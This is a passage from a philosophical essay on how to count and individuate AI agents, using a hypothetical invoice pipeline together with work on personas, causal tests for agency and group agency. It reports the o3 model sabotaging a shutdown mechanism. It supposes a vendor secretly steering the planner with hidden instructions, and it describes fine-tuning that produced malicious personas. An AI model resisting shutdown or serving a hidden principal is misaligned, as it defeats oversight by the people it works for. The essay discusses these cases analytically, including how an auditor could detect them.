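Tuomela's groups come closer to breaking the rule. Lewis-Martin reports that Tuomela allows John and Jane to have a painting group, a book club and a band, each a separate group agent. If they discuss their book while they paint, their activity makes up two group activities at once, so group activities in this sense aren't jealous.

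The case is harder when the same calls serve two *principals*, the people or companies a system acts for. Suppose the company wants to pay its bills as late as it can, but the vendor that built the pipeline has secretly agreed with suppliers to get them paid early. The vendor's hidden instructions steer the planner, and all 60 calls on Monday serve both principals, although their goals conflict.

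If we identify a process by whom it serves, Monday's calls make up two processes, and the adapted criterion loses the mark of jealousy. If we identify it by which components restore which, the calls make up at most one process, because those relations don't depend on how many principals the components serve. The adapted criterion needs the second approach, which makes jealousy almost automatic. But then the company can't learn anything about the conflict from the number of processes, and an auditor who found one self-maintaining process would still have to work out whose goals it was pursuing.

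### Pausing

The company can switch off the invoice system for a month without harming it, whereas a cat will normally die if its heart stops for an hour. Surviving a shutdown doesn't by itself make a pipeline unlike an organism, since a dried tardigrade can also stop and start again. But an active tardigrade has to keep working to stay alive, while software that does no work usually stays as it was.

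The OpenLife budget was meant to make the agents precarious, but it charged them for acting. At first, a timer woke the agent every five minutes, and it spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. A longer interval solved the problem. In the test by Bottleneck Labs, almost every agent spent most of its time asleep, and one slept for over 40 hours straight. An animal that saved energy this way for long enough would starve, but an agent that pays only when it calls a model can last indefinitely by doing nothing, which makes it more like the crystal.

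Whether a paused run can continue depends on what the engineers save. Suppose they stop Monday's run after call 30 and keep every context. When the power returns, call 31 can use those contexts, so in Van Inwagen's terms the run was only suspended. If the software has deleted the contexts, someone must reconstruct them from records. This is closer to reassembling a cat from its scattered atoms, which he thinks would produce a new cat.

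By that standard, Monday's workers don't come back on Tuesday. The pipeline as a whole may still have continued, because an animal can lose and replace some of its cells while its life goes on.

### Copying

Suppose engineers copy the memory store on Monday night and start two pipelines from it on Tuesday, one for European invoices and one for Asian ones. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) asks which of two such copies is the original. Arbel and colleagues add that a copy may include only the weights, the weights and the instructions, or the whole conversation so far, so two copies can inherit different parts of the original's psychology. In *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026), Menon compares such cases to Derek Parfit's puzzles about people who split in two.

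We can treat this case as Van Inwagen treats a dividing amoeba. If Monday's run has ended and the two new pipelines are equally good candidates to continue it, the old process is over and two new ones have begun. But if the original pipeline keeps running while engineers start another from a copy of its records, the original continues and the other is new. The records may be identical in both cases, so the answer depends on the history of the running process.

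Copying a pipeline takes much less work than dividing takes an amoeba, which has to grow and duplicate its internal machinery first. Engineers can copy a text file a thousand times in a few seconds. Counting organisms is manageable partly because they divide slowly and leave physical traces when they do.

In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) tries to make an artificial agent harder to duplicate. The agent contains a tiny neural network, and a program derives the network's 416 weights from a secret key. The agent records each step on a test blockchain (a shared public ledger), which accepts only one continuation of the agent's history. In a later extension, each step also spends some of the agent's funds. The agent ran for 2.36 days, during which its host computer restarted it twice, and the ledger rejected none of its steps.

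Anyone with the key can still recreate the weights, but a copy can't get a second official history. Suzuki acknowledges that the operator can halt or seize the agent. So the ledger makes it unusually clear which history belongs to the agent, but doesn't make the agent self-maintaining.

### Replacing the model

Finally, suppose the company replaces the planner's model with one from another supplier but keeps the planner's instructions and memory store. Arbel and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which an agent receives new weights, then altered instructions, then a new conversation. They compare it to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced it plank by plank, and ask when the original agent would cease to exist.

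A pipeline can meet the adapted criterion even if its parts are replaced, since an organism's parts are also replaced while its life continues. But replacing the model may seem more like replacing a person's brain than a plank in a ship. Van Inwagen holds that a person goes where their brain goes because of the information it holds. A pipeline divides such information between the model's weights, the planner's instructions and the memory store, so we can't use his reasoning to decide which of them the agent goes with.

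Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, follow the records. They define what lasts of an agent at time $t$ as

$$\mathcal{P}_t = (I_t, M_t, B_t)$$

where $I_t$ is a record of the agent's identity, $M_t$ is its private memory, including unfinished work, and $B_t$ is its "body", meaning its code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the harness and the host machine are equipment that the agent uses for a while. All three parts of $\mathcal{P}_t$ may change over time, provided that there is a traceable line of versions and that someone with authority approves the changes.

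This lets Zhao and Zhao separate several cases that people often confuse. Restarting a program or moving it to another machine preserves the agent. Running the same saved state twice at once produces two copies with a shared history, and unless someone coordinates them, they can't both act as the agent's only continuation. A copy set up to run independently, with its own identity and private records, is a new agent. To prevent a move from producing two competing copies, the old installation must stop and lose its authority before the new one starts work.

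The researchers tried this with an agent that was already in use. It moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, switched from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and changed chat services. It kept its identity record, memory, code and list of 22 past tasks. In a separate study, five new agents each began a simple arithmetic task with Codex, continued it with another AI system called Muse, and returned to Codex. All five succeeded at the first attempt, as did five comparison agents that stayed with Codex. In another trial, the researchers killed a worker before it could reply. A new worker finished the task from the saved state, and the software rejected a reply that carried the old request's label.

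These trials show that an agent's records and unfinished work can survive a change of model, at least for simple tasks under supervision. But a person passed requests to Muse, and under the design people decide which installation has authority, so the trials don't show that the agent maintains itself. Zhao and Zhao claim only administrative continuity, and they accept that an authorised successor may behave differently from its predecessor.

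Zhao and Zhao's definition is useful to a company that needs to know which installation may make payments. It also captures how an organism's pattern can last while its parts come and go. But a cat maintains its own pattern, while this agent depends on engineers to preserve it. The rule about authority also works only on installations that follow it. Anyone who copied the folder and its passwords to a second server could create a rival with the same records and the same ability to pay. As they acknowledge, stopping such a rival would take outside measures, such as cancelling the passwords.

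## Deciding which parts share a set of goals

The main alternative to both versions of Van Inwagen's criterion is to count one agent for each set of beliefs and goals that fit together and jointly produce action. On this approach, it doesn't matter whether the components compose anything or can restart one another.

### Beliefs and goals that work together

Arbel and colleagues rely on a principle that they credit to John Locke but state in modern terms. Applied to agents, it holds that beliefs and goals belong to the same agent if and only if they tend to combine with one another, and with no others, to produce action. Suppose you want milk and believe that the corner shop is shut, so you go to the supermarket. Your neighbour may also believe that the shop is shut, but that doesn't affect where you go unless your neighbour tells you. So the desire and the belief that led you there belong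 to one agent, and your neighbour's belief belongs to another.

A collection of AI components whose goals changed from minute to minute wouldn't count as an agent, because nobody could predict how it would respond to a penalty.

The principle is hard to apply to the invoice system because it doesn't specify how close the connection between parts has to be. The planner has an instruction to pay a supplier by Friday, a worker has read the amount from the invoice, and the payment depends on both. But the planner and the worker affect each other only through messages, as you and your neighbour do. Neither answer to whether messages are enough is attractive. If they are, you and your neighbour become one agent whenever you talk, and if they never are, a planner that loses its context and resumes from its own notes in the memory store becomes a different agent.

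It can also be unclear what counts as sharing a goal. Arbel and colleagues describe *indexical* goals, which an agent satisfies only by achieving something itself. If you want to climb Kilimanjaro, your friend's climb doesn't satisfy your goal. If all four workers want the invoices paid and don't mind who pays them, they will pass work to whichever is free. But if each worker wants to be the one that pays the most invoices, they will compete for the easy ones. We could describe each competing worker's goal in the same words, but they wouldn't share a goal in the sense that matters for counting agents.

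Arbel and colleagues list six things that make coherent sets of goals hard to find among AI systems. We have already met two of them, copying and the gradual replacement of an agent's parts. The other four are:

- **Swarms.** When an assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, it is hard to see where one bundle of beliefs and desires stops and the next begins.
- **Cooperation between models.** Models from different companies can work together so smoothly that knowing who made each one doesn't help.
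- **Short and long lives.** Some instances exist for a few minutes and others for years, so one rule may not suit both.
- **Limits on observation.** Researchers can't yet read a model's goals from its weights, so they have to infer them from its behaviour.

Finally, even with a perfect definition of an agent, we could not apply any test in this section without evidence about which goals the parts have.

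### From the model to the persona

We need to know what kind of thing has goals before asking whether several components share them. For language models, philosophers have proposed a series of candidates, usually because the previous one gave a strange result in some case.

Chalmers describes the thing we talk to as a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, whether or not it has a real mind. Beckmann and Butlin set out his five requirements for the thing we talk to: it must do the processing it seems to do, last through a conversation, have apparent beliefs and desires that cohere, have the quasi-beliefs it appears to have, and be a single unified system.

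Chalmers rejects the obvious candidate, the model, because a model is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs and desires fits it. In the invoice system, the planner and the workers run the same model, but one worker may be trying to finish quickly while another is trying to resolve a doubtful invoice.

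A physical instance is at least a concrete thing that changes. But conversations move between machines and share chips. If goals belonged to physical instances, the planner's goals would pass from machine to machine during a single run, and one chip might have the goals of paying a supplier and comforting a stranger at once.

These problems lead us to treat the virtual instance, which we have been calling an instance, as the unit that has goals. The invoice system then has six such units: the planner, the four workers and the checker. The difficult case for this view is a change of model. Some services switch between a standard model and a slower reasoning model mid-conversation, so what seems to the user like one partner would be two instances.

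Chalmers therefore prefers the *thread*, a chain of instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before. In a talk at Caltech, he called the result "thread-bound quasi-agents" and drew parallels with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have an operation that separates their memories of work and home. One brain in the series supports two separate streams of memory, much as one model supports many conversations.

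Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the question of which physical or virtual thing we are talking to interesting but ultimately a dead end. That may be right for someone who only wants to chat, but a company that wants to know whether its planner will keep the same priorities after a model change has a practical reason to ask.

Beckmann and Butlin think that changing the model replaces one mind with another. As a model processes each token, it stores intermediate results that later steps use. In Llama 3 70B, which is much smaller than the leading models, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions. Some of what these links carry resembles an intention. Researchers gave a Claude model a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. They found that the model had represented the word "rabbit" before starting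 its line, and that this representation steered the words leading up to the rhyme.

A different model can't use those stored results. It has to process the text again and build its own, so if the switch came after the words "His hunger", the new model might finish the line with "habit" instead. This is also a reply to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that little more than the transcript links one step of a conversation to the next, and that the lasting conversation partner is an illusion.

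I find this persuasive for plans that the model hasn't written down. But a planner in a pipeline has to write down much of its plan, because the workers need instructions. If the company changes the planner's model after the instructions are sent, the new model can read them and carry on. The thread may therefore be a better unit for predicting what a pipeline will do than for explaining how a model writes a rhyme.

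It is hard to count either the instance or the thread as one agent when the model's character changes during a conversation. Chalmers reports that people write to him about a conscious being, which he calls Aura, that they say has emerged from their long exchanges with a language model. If Aura's values differ from those of the assistant that began the conversation, no single coherent set of goals covers the whole thread.

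Beckmann and Butlin take such characters seriously because researchers can now find traces of them inside models. They use *persona* to mean a stable, recognisable set of dispositions that we can interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits. A *persona vector* is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Researchers can strengthen the trait by adding activity in that direction, or weaken it by removing activity.

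These directions help explain why training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code also changed its answers to questions unrelated to code. The trained model gave harmful or anti-human answers to half the questions in one such evaluation, while models trained on secure code gave none. It seems that the model already had the makings of a malicious character, and that training shifted it towards that character as well as teaching it to write insecure code.

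Goals also appear to depend on the persona. Gilg and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Butlin describe, found a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the model's normal assistant persona, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. In a malicious persona, it was strong for phishing.

Beckmann and Butlin also ran an experiment. They gave the model Qwen 3 32B an Aura conversation, then slightly altered the stored results for its earlier replies, pushing them towards the assistant persona without changing the text. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten without the alteration, and a language model every time with it. The experiment used one model and one conversation, but it suggests that the text alone doesn't determine which character continues.

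We can count minds by persona in two ways. On the *instance-persona view*, each stretch of a conversation with one persona has its own mind, so the invoice system normally has six minds but could gain a seventh if a worker's persona changed halfway through Monday. On the *model-persona view*, the same persona in the same model is one mind wherever it appears. If every component stayed in its assistant persona, the system would have two minds, one shared by the planner and the workers and one for the checker.

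The model-persona view makes sense of a user who loses an account, coaxes the same model back into its Aura persona, and feels that an old friend has returned. But the new Aura remembers nothing of the old one, and two Auras in different conversations can believe contradictory things. The view also depends on personas having fairly sharp boundaries, and there is still little evidence that they do.

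A little behavioural evidence suggests that models care about more than one conversation. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt asked it to let "the machine" shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt warned that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues conclude that some models extend their self-concern to copies. They may be right, but a warning about never running again may also prompt a model to act like a frightened machine in a story.

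Most of this work concerns a single conversational partner, and none of these units normally includes both the planner and the checker. A persona may be the kind of thing that has goals, but we still need a way to find out whether several instances are pursuing the same goals.

### A causal test for agents

One way to look for goals is to change the consequences of an action and see whether the behaviour changes too. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably set a different one if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may be just the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

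Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It decides to go left or right, which we can call $D$. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips to the other side otherwise. Its final position is $X$. There is cheese on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise, and $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

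$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

Going left gives the mouse a chance of only 0.3. But if someone usually puts the cheese on the left, so that $q = 0.1$, the two chances swap, and the mouse will go left if it knows this.

An ordinary causal diagram for this example has arrows from $D$ to $X$ and from $X$ to $U$. It shows that the mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese, but not that the mouse chooses *because* of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair every variable $V$ with a *mechanism* $\tilde V$, which fixes how $V$ depends on the variables that directly affect it. Here $\tilde X$ contains the chance of slipping, $\tilde U$ contains the cheese's usual place, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's rule for choosing. Moving the cheese changes the rule, so there is an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$.

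The test then works as follows:

1. Choose the variables, and make sure there is a way to measure and change each one and its mechanism.
2. Change one mechanism while holding everything else fixed except the mechanism whose response you want to observe. If that other mechanism changes, draw an arrow to it.
3. Call an arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ *terminal* if it passes two checks. $\tilde V$ must still respond to $\tilde W$ when $W$ no longer affects anything further on, and it must stop responding when $V$ no longer affects anything further on.
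4. Label $V$ a decision if a terminal arrow leads to its mechanism. Label $W$ a utility, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake, if a terminal arrow leads from its mechanism.
5. Put decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect into one group, and count each group as one agent.

The terminal arrows separate what an agent wants from what is merely useful to it. The mouse takes account of the ice only because the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese. If its position didn't affect this outcome, the mouse would stop adjusting to the chance of slipping. So the arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$ isn't terminal, and the mouse's goal is to get the cheese rather than to reach a particular square.

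Kenton and colleagues also apply the test to an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning (training by reward). The actor chooses an action $A$. The critic supplies $Q$, a list of the reward it expects from each possible action. The action affects the state of the world $S$, which determines the actual reward $R$. The actor tries to maximise the critic's score for the action it chose, and the critic tries to make that score match the actual reward, so their two utilities are

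$$Y = Q(A), \qquad W = -(R - Y)^2$$

Suppose someone changes how actions affect the world, so that an action that used to earn a high reward now earns little. The critic revises its list because its old predictions have become inaccurate. The actor then changes its behaviour too, but it would keep choosing the same action if we held the critic's rule fixed. So there is an arrow from $\tilde S$ to $\tilde Q$ but none from $\tilde S$ to $\tilde A$. The test therefore finds two agents with different goals: the actor's is to follow the critic's predictions, and the critic's is to make those predictions accurate.

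Neither the actor nor the critic aims at reward on its own, but together they get it. Kenton and colleagues warn that a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent would suggest that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, which is false in any practical sense. They also give a diagram with fewer variables, in which a single agent does try to influence the reward. They consider both this diagram and the two-agent one accurate.

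*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the test's distinction between ordinary variables and mechanisms is arbitrary. The test finds an agent if we draw the mouse's world with mechanism variables, but none if we draw essentially the same causes as ordinary variables. The paper also objects that the test assumes some variables represent what agents want, and that it gives a yes-or-no answer when agency seems to come in degrees. Its alternative uses ordinary causal diagrams to measure how well a supposed goal predicts a system's behaviour. This seems better suited to language models, which often pursue a goal on most attempts but not all.

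### Raising the late fee

We can try the causal test on the invoice system. Suppose suppliers charge nothing for late payment, and the company earns a little interest by holding its money. The system pays most invoices at the end of the month. Now the suppliers start charging $100 for each day a payment is late.

We need four variables: the planner's schedule, whether the workers pay unclear invoices at once or stop to ask, the date of payment, and the total cost. Introducing the fee changes the mechanism for total cost, because cost now depends differently on the payment date.

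The auditor should put the new fee terms where the planner and all the workers will read them. If the terms appear only on invoices that the planner never reads, its failure to react doesn't show that it is indifferent to cost. The auditor should also run the same invoices many times with and without the fee, using a test account so that no real money moves.

The auditor then has to test the components separately. The auditor can replay the planner's old schedule to see whether the workers react on their own, and replace the workers with a fixed procedure to see whether the planner does.

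| What reacts to the fee | What this would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only the planner | The planner tries to keep costs down, and the workers carry out its schedule |
| Only the workers | The workers try to keep costs down, whatever the planner schedules |
| The planner and the workers, each with the other held fixed | They aim at the same result, but may be one agent or several |
| The whole system, but not the planner or the workers on their own | The reaction depends on another component or on the staff |
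| Nothing | There is no sign of a goal concerning late fees |

A reaction to the fee doesn't prove that the system has a goal, because the word "fee" alone might make a model hurry. To check, the auditor can arrange for the bank to release every payment on the last day of the month, whatever the system does. A planner whose goal is to save money should then stop rushing, because rushing no longer saves any.

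The planner may also keep costs down only as a means to another goal. Suppose the checker scores each run and gives expensive runs low scores. If the auditor removes cost from the score and the planner stops reacting to the fee, it was pursuing a high score rather than savings. We should then expect it to ignore any expense that the checker overlooks.

If the planner and the workers both react, the causal test groups them as one agent, which is a known weakness. Kenton and colleagues describe a person and a robot that share a utility, although only the person knows their own preferences. The test wrongly assigns all the decisions to one agent. They hope that a condition about what each decision-maker can recall might separate the two.

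The Lockean principle suggests why such a condition is needed. It treats agents as sets of beliefs and goals, and two people can have the same goal but different beliefs. The four workers have separate contexts, so one worker's context may show that an invoice is a duplicate while another worker is preparing to pay it. A shared goal of avoiding fees wouldn't make them one agent if that information never reached the worker that needed it. To decide between one agent and several, the auditor should also give one worker a fact and check whether the others act on it when it is relevant.

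The whole system might also react even if neither the planner nor the workers would react on their own. The checker might detect the fee and write a note in the memory store, which the planner then follows. The planner would then be like the actor, which changes only when the critic's advice does. Or nothing might change until the staff see the bill a month later and rewrite the planner's instructions, in which case the thing that adapts includes the staff.

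Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room. But they do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the policy stops adapting when training ends.

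The implication for a language model is less clear. Its weights don't change during Monday's run either, but it can read about the fee and act differently straight away. The model fails the test if we treat the notice as one more input, because it follows the same fixed rule before and after the notice, but it can pass if we treat the notice as information about the consequences of its actions. This is an example of the arbitrariness that *Measuring Goal-Directedness* criticizes. For predicting what the invoice system will do, it makes more sense to treat the notice as information about consequences, as we would with a human clerk.

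### Why behaviour may not reveal the goals

Critics of goal-based tests often point out that we can read a goal into almost anything. A rock, for example, behaves as if it wanted to stay where it is. The causal test rules out the rock, but many other systems pass it once we count the people behind a product as part of the system. A toaster and its designers pass together, because they would adapt if customers began to prefer darker toast.

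The goal we find also depends on the variables we choose. If the auditor leaves out cost and records only the date of payment, the test may identify early payment as the goal, even though the system's only goal was to avoid fees. Kenton and colleagues accept this and regard a choice of variables as a frame for describing a system.

It is best to attribute goals that help us predict what a system will do in new conditions. Goldstein and Lederman, whom Beckmann and Butlin discuss, look for simple and coherent sets of beliefs and desires that predict behaviour well, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. For example, if a system wants to avoid fees, we can predict that it will pay late when there is no fee. We can't predict anything from "it wants to do whatever it does", because that description fits every possible observation.

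A harder problem is that different goals can produce the same behaviour. The vendor described earlier had secretly agreed with suppliers to get them paid early. While there is a fee for late payment, a system that serves the vendor will behave like one whose goal is to save the company money. The auditor has to test the system under conditions where these goals lead to different actions, for example by removing the fee and offering the company a discount for waiting. A system that still pays early is probably serving somebody else, although it may be following an old habit.

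Different behaviour can also come from the same goal. One worker may pay at once because its supplier charges a late fee, while another waits because its supplier doesn't. An auditor who saw only the payment dates might conclude that the two workers had different goals.

No finite set of trials can rule out every hidden goal, but evidence from inside the models may eventually help. If researchers could find a direction that reliably tracked a model's preferences, they could compare what the planner and the workers favour without waiting for their goals to conflict. The result from Gilg and colleagues is encouraging, but the preferences they measured changed with the persona, so a reading taken under one persona might not apply under another.

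The last objection is that one system can pass at several levels. The planner may adapt to the fee by itself, the whole invoice system may adapt, and the company certainly will. The actor-critic example likewise contains one agent or two, depending on how much detail we include. Whether an agent can have other agents as parts is a separate question about groups. But we don't always have to use the same level to explain and predict behaviour. Someone who wants to know when suppliers will be paid can treat the invoice system as one agent, but to find out why a worker queried a particular invoice, they will need to consider that worker's goals and information.

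### When goals and self-maintenance give different counts

A set of model calls can pass the goal test and fail the adapted criterion, or the reverse. Suppose that the planner and the workers all react to late fees, share what they learn, and give way to whichever of them can save the most money. This is good evidence that they are one agent. But the planner can restart the workers and none of them can restart the planner, so they don't form a self-maintaining system.

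Suppose one trading program buys computer parts for a factory and another sells them for a warehouse. Each can repair and restart the other and replace the machine and files the other runs on, and has reason to, because neither can trade without a partner. They form a closed core, so the adapted criterion counts them as one system if their activity also has the other marks. But their goals conflict, because the buyer tries to get a low price and the seller tries to get a high one.

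The buyer and seller programs needn't share even the goal of keeping each other running, as the check for terminal arrows shows. If the buyer found another warehouse and no longer needed this seller, it would stop repairing the seller, so it values the repairs only for the sake of trade. Although the programs maintain one system, they pursue two sets of goals, and anyone who wants to predict the price of the parts should count them as two agents.

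## When a group of agents is itself an agent

Several agents can share a goal without being one agent. The four workers, for example, might all want to avoid late fees but know different things about the invoices. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is itself an agent when it forms attitudes, keeps them consistent and acts on them. The group needn't be an organism, and its members needn't keep one another going, which Lewis-Martin's account does require.

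### What a group needs

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both together. These conditions don't specify what the states are made of, and List thinks agents can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware". In a company, the hardware is people and their procedures.

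List calls group agents a special case of artificial intelligence. That isn't the same as saying that several AI systems can make up a group agent. He observes that computer scientists who study multi-agent systems write more about how the agents interact than about whether the whole is an agent. But if electronic systems can be agents, and suitably organised agents can make up another agent, his theory allows a pipeline to be a group agent.

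List thinks that acting together doesn't by itself make a group an agent. When workers go on strike or villagers cooperate to provide a public good, he thinks the only agents are the individuals. He accepts that a group is an agent when we can't explain what happens without treating it as one. Economists treat firms as rational agents, for example, and some theories of international relations do the same with states. If our best explanations need group agents, he argues, we have a provisional reason to think they are real, just as we have for electromagnetic fields. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), he applies similar reasoning to single AI systems, but adds that a useful explanation is only evidence of agency, in the same way that a driving licence is evidence of the ability to drive and not the ability itself.

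It is less clear that we need a group agent to explain the invoice system. An engineer with complete logs could explain each of Monday's 60 calls separately, though treating the system as one agent may still help predict what it will do next.

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) explains why a shared outlook doesn't make a group an agent. Anthony Quinton had argued that a group believes something only in the sense that all or most of its members do. Pettit replies that it would then be arbitrary to count the group as a subject alongside its members, because every subset with a majority view would qualify equally. It also isn't enough for the members all to know what the others intend, because they might have a convention that the group believes whatever most of them vote for at the time, and its beliefs could then contradict one another.

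Pettit therefore requires *rational unity*. An agent that believes $p$ and learns that $p$ implies $q$ must, within reasonable limits, come to believe $q$ or give up one of its other beliefs. Groups that decide by majority can easily fail this requirement.

### Three workers vote on an invoice

Suppose three of the workers vote on each large invoice. The company's rule is to pay if and only if the invoice is genuine and the goods arrived.

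| | Is the invoice genuine? | Did the goods arrive? | Should we pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worker 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Worker 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Each worker has applied the rule correctly. But if we write $G$ for "the invoice is genuine", $A$ for "the goods arrived" and $P$ for "we should pay", the majority accepts

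$$G, \qquad A, \qquad P \leftrightarrow (G \wedge A), \qquad \neg P$$

and these can't all be true. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this problem in courts with several judges. Pettit gives the example of three judges who must find a defendant liable if the defendant's negligence caused the harm and the defendant had a duty of care. Each point gets two votes out of three, but only one judge accepts both.

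The trouble comes from having different majorities for the two premises. If $g$ of $n$ voters accept $G$ and $a$ of them accept $A$, then at least $g + a - n$ accept both. Here that is $2 + 2 - 3 = 1$, which isn't a majority. We can be sure of avoiding the conflict only if

$$g + a - n > \frac{n}{2}$$

which means that the two majorities must average more than three quarters of the voters. With three premises they must average more than five sixths. In an example of Pettit's with three premises, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. Two out of three agree that the danger is serious, two that the protection would work, and two that they could bear the loss of pay. Yet all three employees reject the sacrifice, because each rejects one of the premises.

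One solution is to vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion from the results. The invoice system then accepts that the invoice is genuine and that the goods arrived, so it pays. Its judgments are consistent, but two of the three workers would have refused to pay. Worker 2 doubts the delivery and Worker 3 doubts the invoice, so each is outvoted 2 to 1.

The workers' conclusions about payment don't determine what the group decides. Suppose Worker 3 had accepted the invoice and doubted the delivery, as Worker 2 does. The three would still have answered yes, no and no on payment, but under the same rule the group would refuse to pay, because the workers would reject the delivery premise by 2 to 1. List cites more general formal results showing that a group usually can't stay rational if it settles each question by looking only at its members' views on that question.

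Other rules would also keep the group consistent. The group could keep the vote against payment and give up one of the premises, let a single worker decide everything, or treat a premise as false unless all three workers accept it. Under the last rule, it would refuse to pay this invoice. A company more worried about fraud than late fees might prefer that, because a consistent decision can still be wrong. If the goods never arrived, the system has wasted the company's money by following the premise rule.

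A sceptic may also point out that a spreadsheet could apply the premise rule just by counting two columns and checking whether both had a majority. The sceptic is right that a result most members reject doesn't prove that there is another agent. Pettit's case is stronger for groups that are bound by their earlier decisions.

### Living with earlier judgments

People often vote the same way for different reasons, so a group may have no shared premises to vote on. Pettit thinks such groups will still run into the problem over time. In his example, a political party decides by majority in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September it has to decide whether to increase other spending. Each member may have a consistent view of the budget while a majority votes for each of three policies that are inconsistent together. A party that did this regularly would become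 a laughing-stock. It can sometimes withdraw an earlier commitment, but if it did so whenever a new vote conflicted with one, nobody could rely on it.

A pipeline can have the same problem. Suppose the three workers decide on Monday that a supplier's delivery notes are reliable. On Tuesday three new workers decide that the system should pay any genuine invoice that comes with a reliable delivery note. On Wednesday a genuine invoice arrives from this supplier with a delivery note, and two of that day's workers want to hold the payment. To find out whether the system has anything like Pettit's rational unity, we can ask where it stores its joint judgments, what detects a conflict between them, and what keeps later calls consistent with them.

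Monday's contexts no longer exist, so the judgment about delivery notes has to be in the memory store. The record must also show that the judgment is the group's, because one worker's comment that the delivery notes look fine doesn't commit the others to anything.

Some component must then detect that holding the payment conflicts with the earlier votes. If the system records its judgments in a fixed logical form, an ordinary program can check them for contradictions. If it records them in free text, a model has to check them, and it may fail to detect that "hold for now" conflicts with a decision to pay.

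Detecting the conflict helps only if it changes what the system does. The harness could copy the earlier judgments into each worker's context. Pettit points out that knowing group S has made a commitment gives you no reason to honour it unless you also know that *we* are S, so the copied text must identify the judgments as commitments of the system the worker is working for. A worker might still ignore them. A stricter method is to have the harness block any decision on the invoice until the system has either followed its earlier judgments or recorded that it is withdrawing one.

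An auditor can test this by running Wednesday's invoice many times with Monday's record in the memory store and many times without it. If the results are the same, the record isn't guiding the system. The auditor should also add evidence that the supplier has forged some of its delivery notes. A rational agent would then reconsider Monday's judgment, whereas a system that still paid would be following the record blindly.

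It also matters who resolves the conflicts. Some philosophers say that a real agent's attitudes must come from its own organisation, not from remote control. Pettit thinks this is no problem for human groups, because they form their judgments internally, but it could be one for a pipeline. If the company's staff remove contradictions from the memory store every evening, then they are part of what keeps the pipeline's attitudes consistent. It seems less of a problem if engineers only wrote the rules in advance, since the founders of a company do much the same when they write its constitution.

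The original invoice system would probably fail the check because the planner makes the decisions. If the planner forms all the judgments and the workers only report to it, we could call the planner an agent with helpers. But Pettit allows a group to delegate decisions to its officers, so one powerful component doesn't rule out a group agent. A useful test is to replace the planner and keep the records. If the new planner sticks to the old judgments even where it would have decided differently, those judgments belong to more than one planner.

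Pettit says people can endorse a group's procedures without voting on them, provided that they could leave or object and choose not to. A worker in a pipeline usually can't leave, and its objections have no effect unless engineers have provided for them. This is an important difference between workers and human members, but it doesn't show that the whole isn't an agent, since a person is an agent even though their nerve cells can't leave.

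### If a company is not an object

Pettit counts a group agent as a subject in addition to its members. He answers the objection that this counts the same people twice by arguing that the group can't exist without members but can have attitudes that none of them has. In the electrocution case, the premise rule commits the group to giving up the pay rise before any employee intends to do so.

Van Inwagen would deny that a company's employees compose anything. Each employee has a life, but their joint activity doesn't constitute one. If he is right, then either only a single object can be an agent, in which case no company is strictly an agent, or several things can be an agent together without composing anything.

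The best argument for denying that companies are agents comes from Van Inwagen's claim that thinking needs a single thinker. A company seems able to do everything it does without any thinking beyond that of its members. When a committee follows the premise rule, the members judge the premises, the chair works out the conclusion and someone acts on it. Pettit himself accepts that copying all the members, with their judgments and their willingness to follow the procedure, would also copy all the group's judgments. "The company wants to expand" can then be true because of how its people are arranged, just as Van Inwagen thinks sentences about chairs can be true because of how particles are arranged.

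List would reply that we need companies in our explanations. But demographers need the average household in theirs, and nobody concludes that a household with 1.9 children exists. List could answer that the average household never does anything, whereas a firm's plans can explain why it bought a rival. That difference is real, but Van Inwagen can still say that the people arranged as the firm made the plans and bought the rival.

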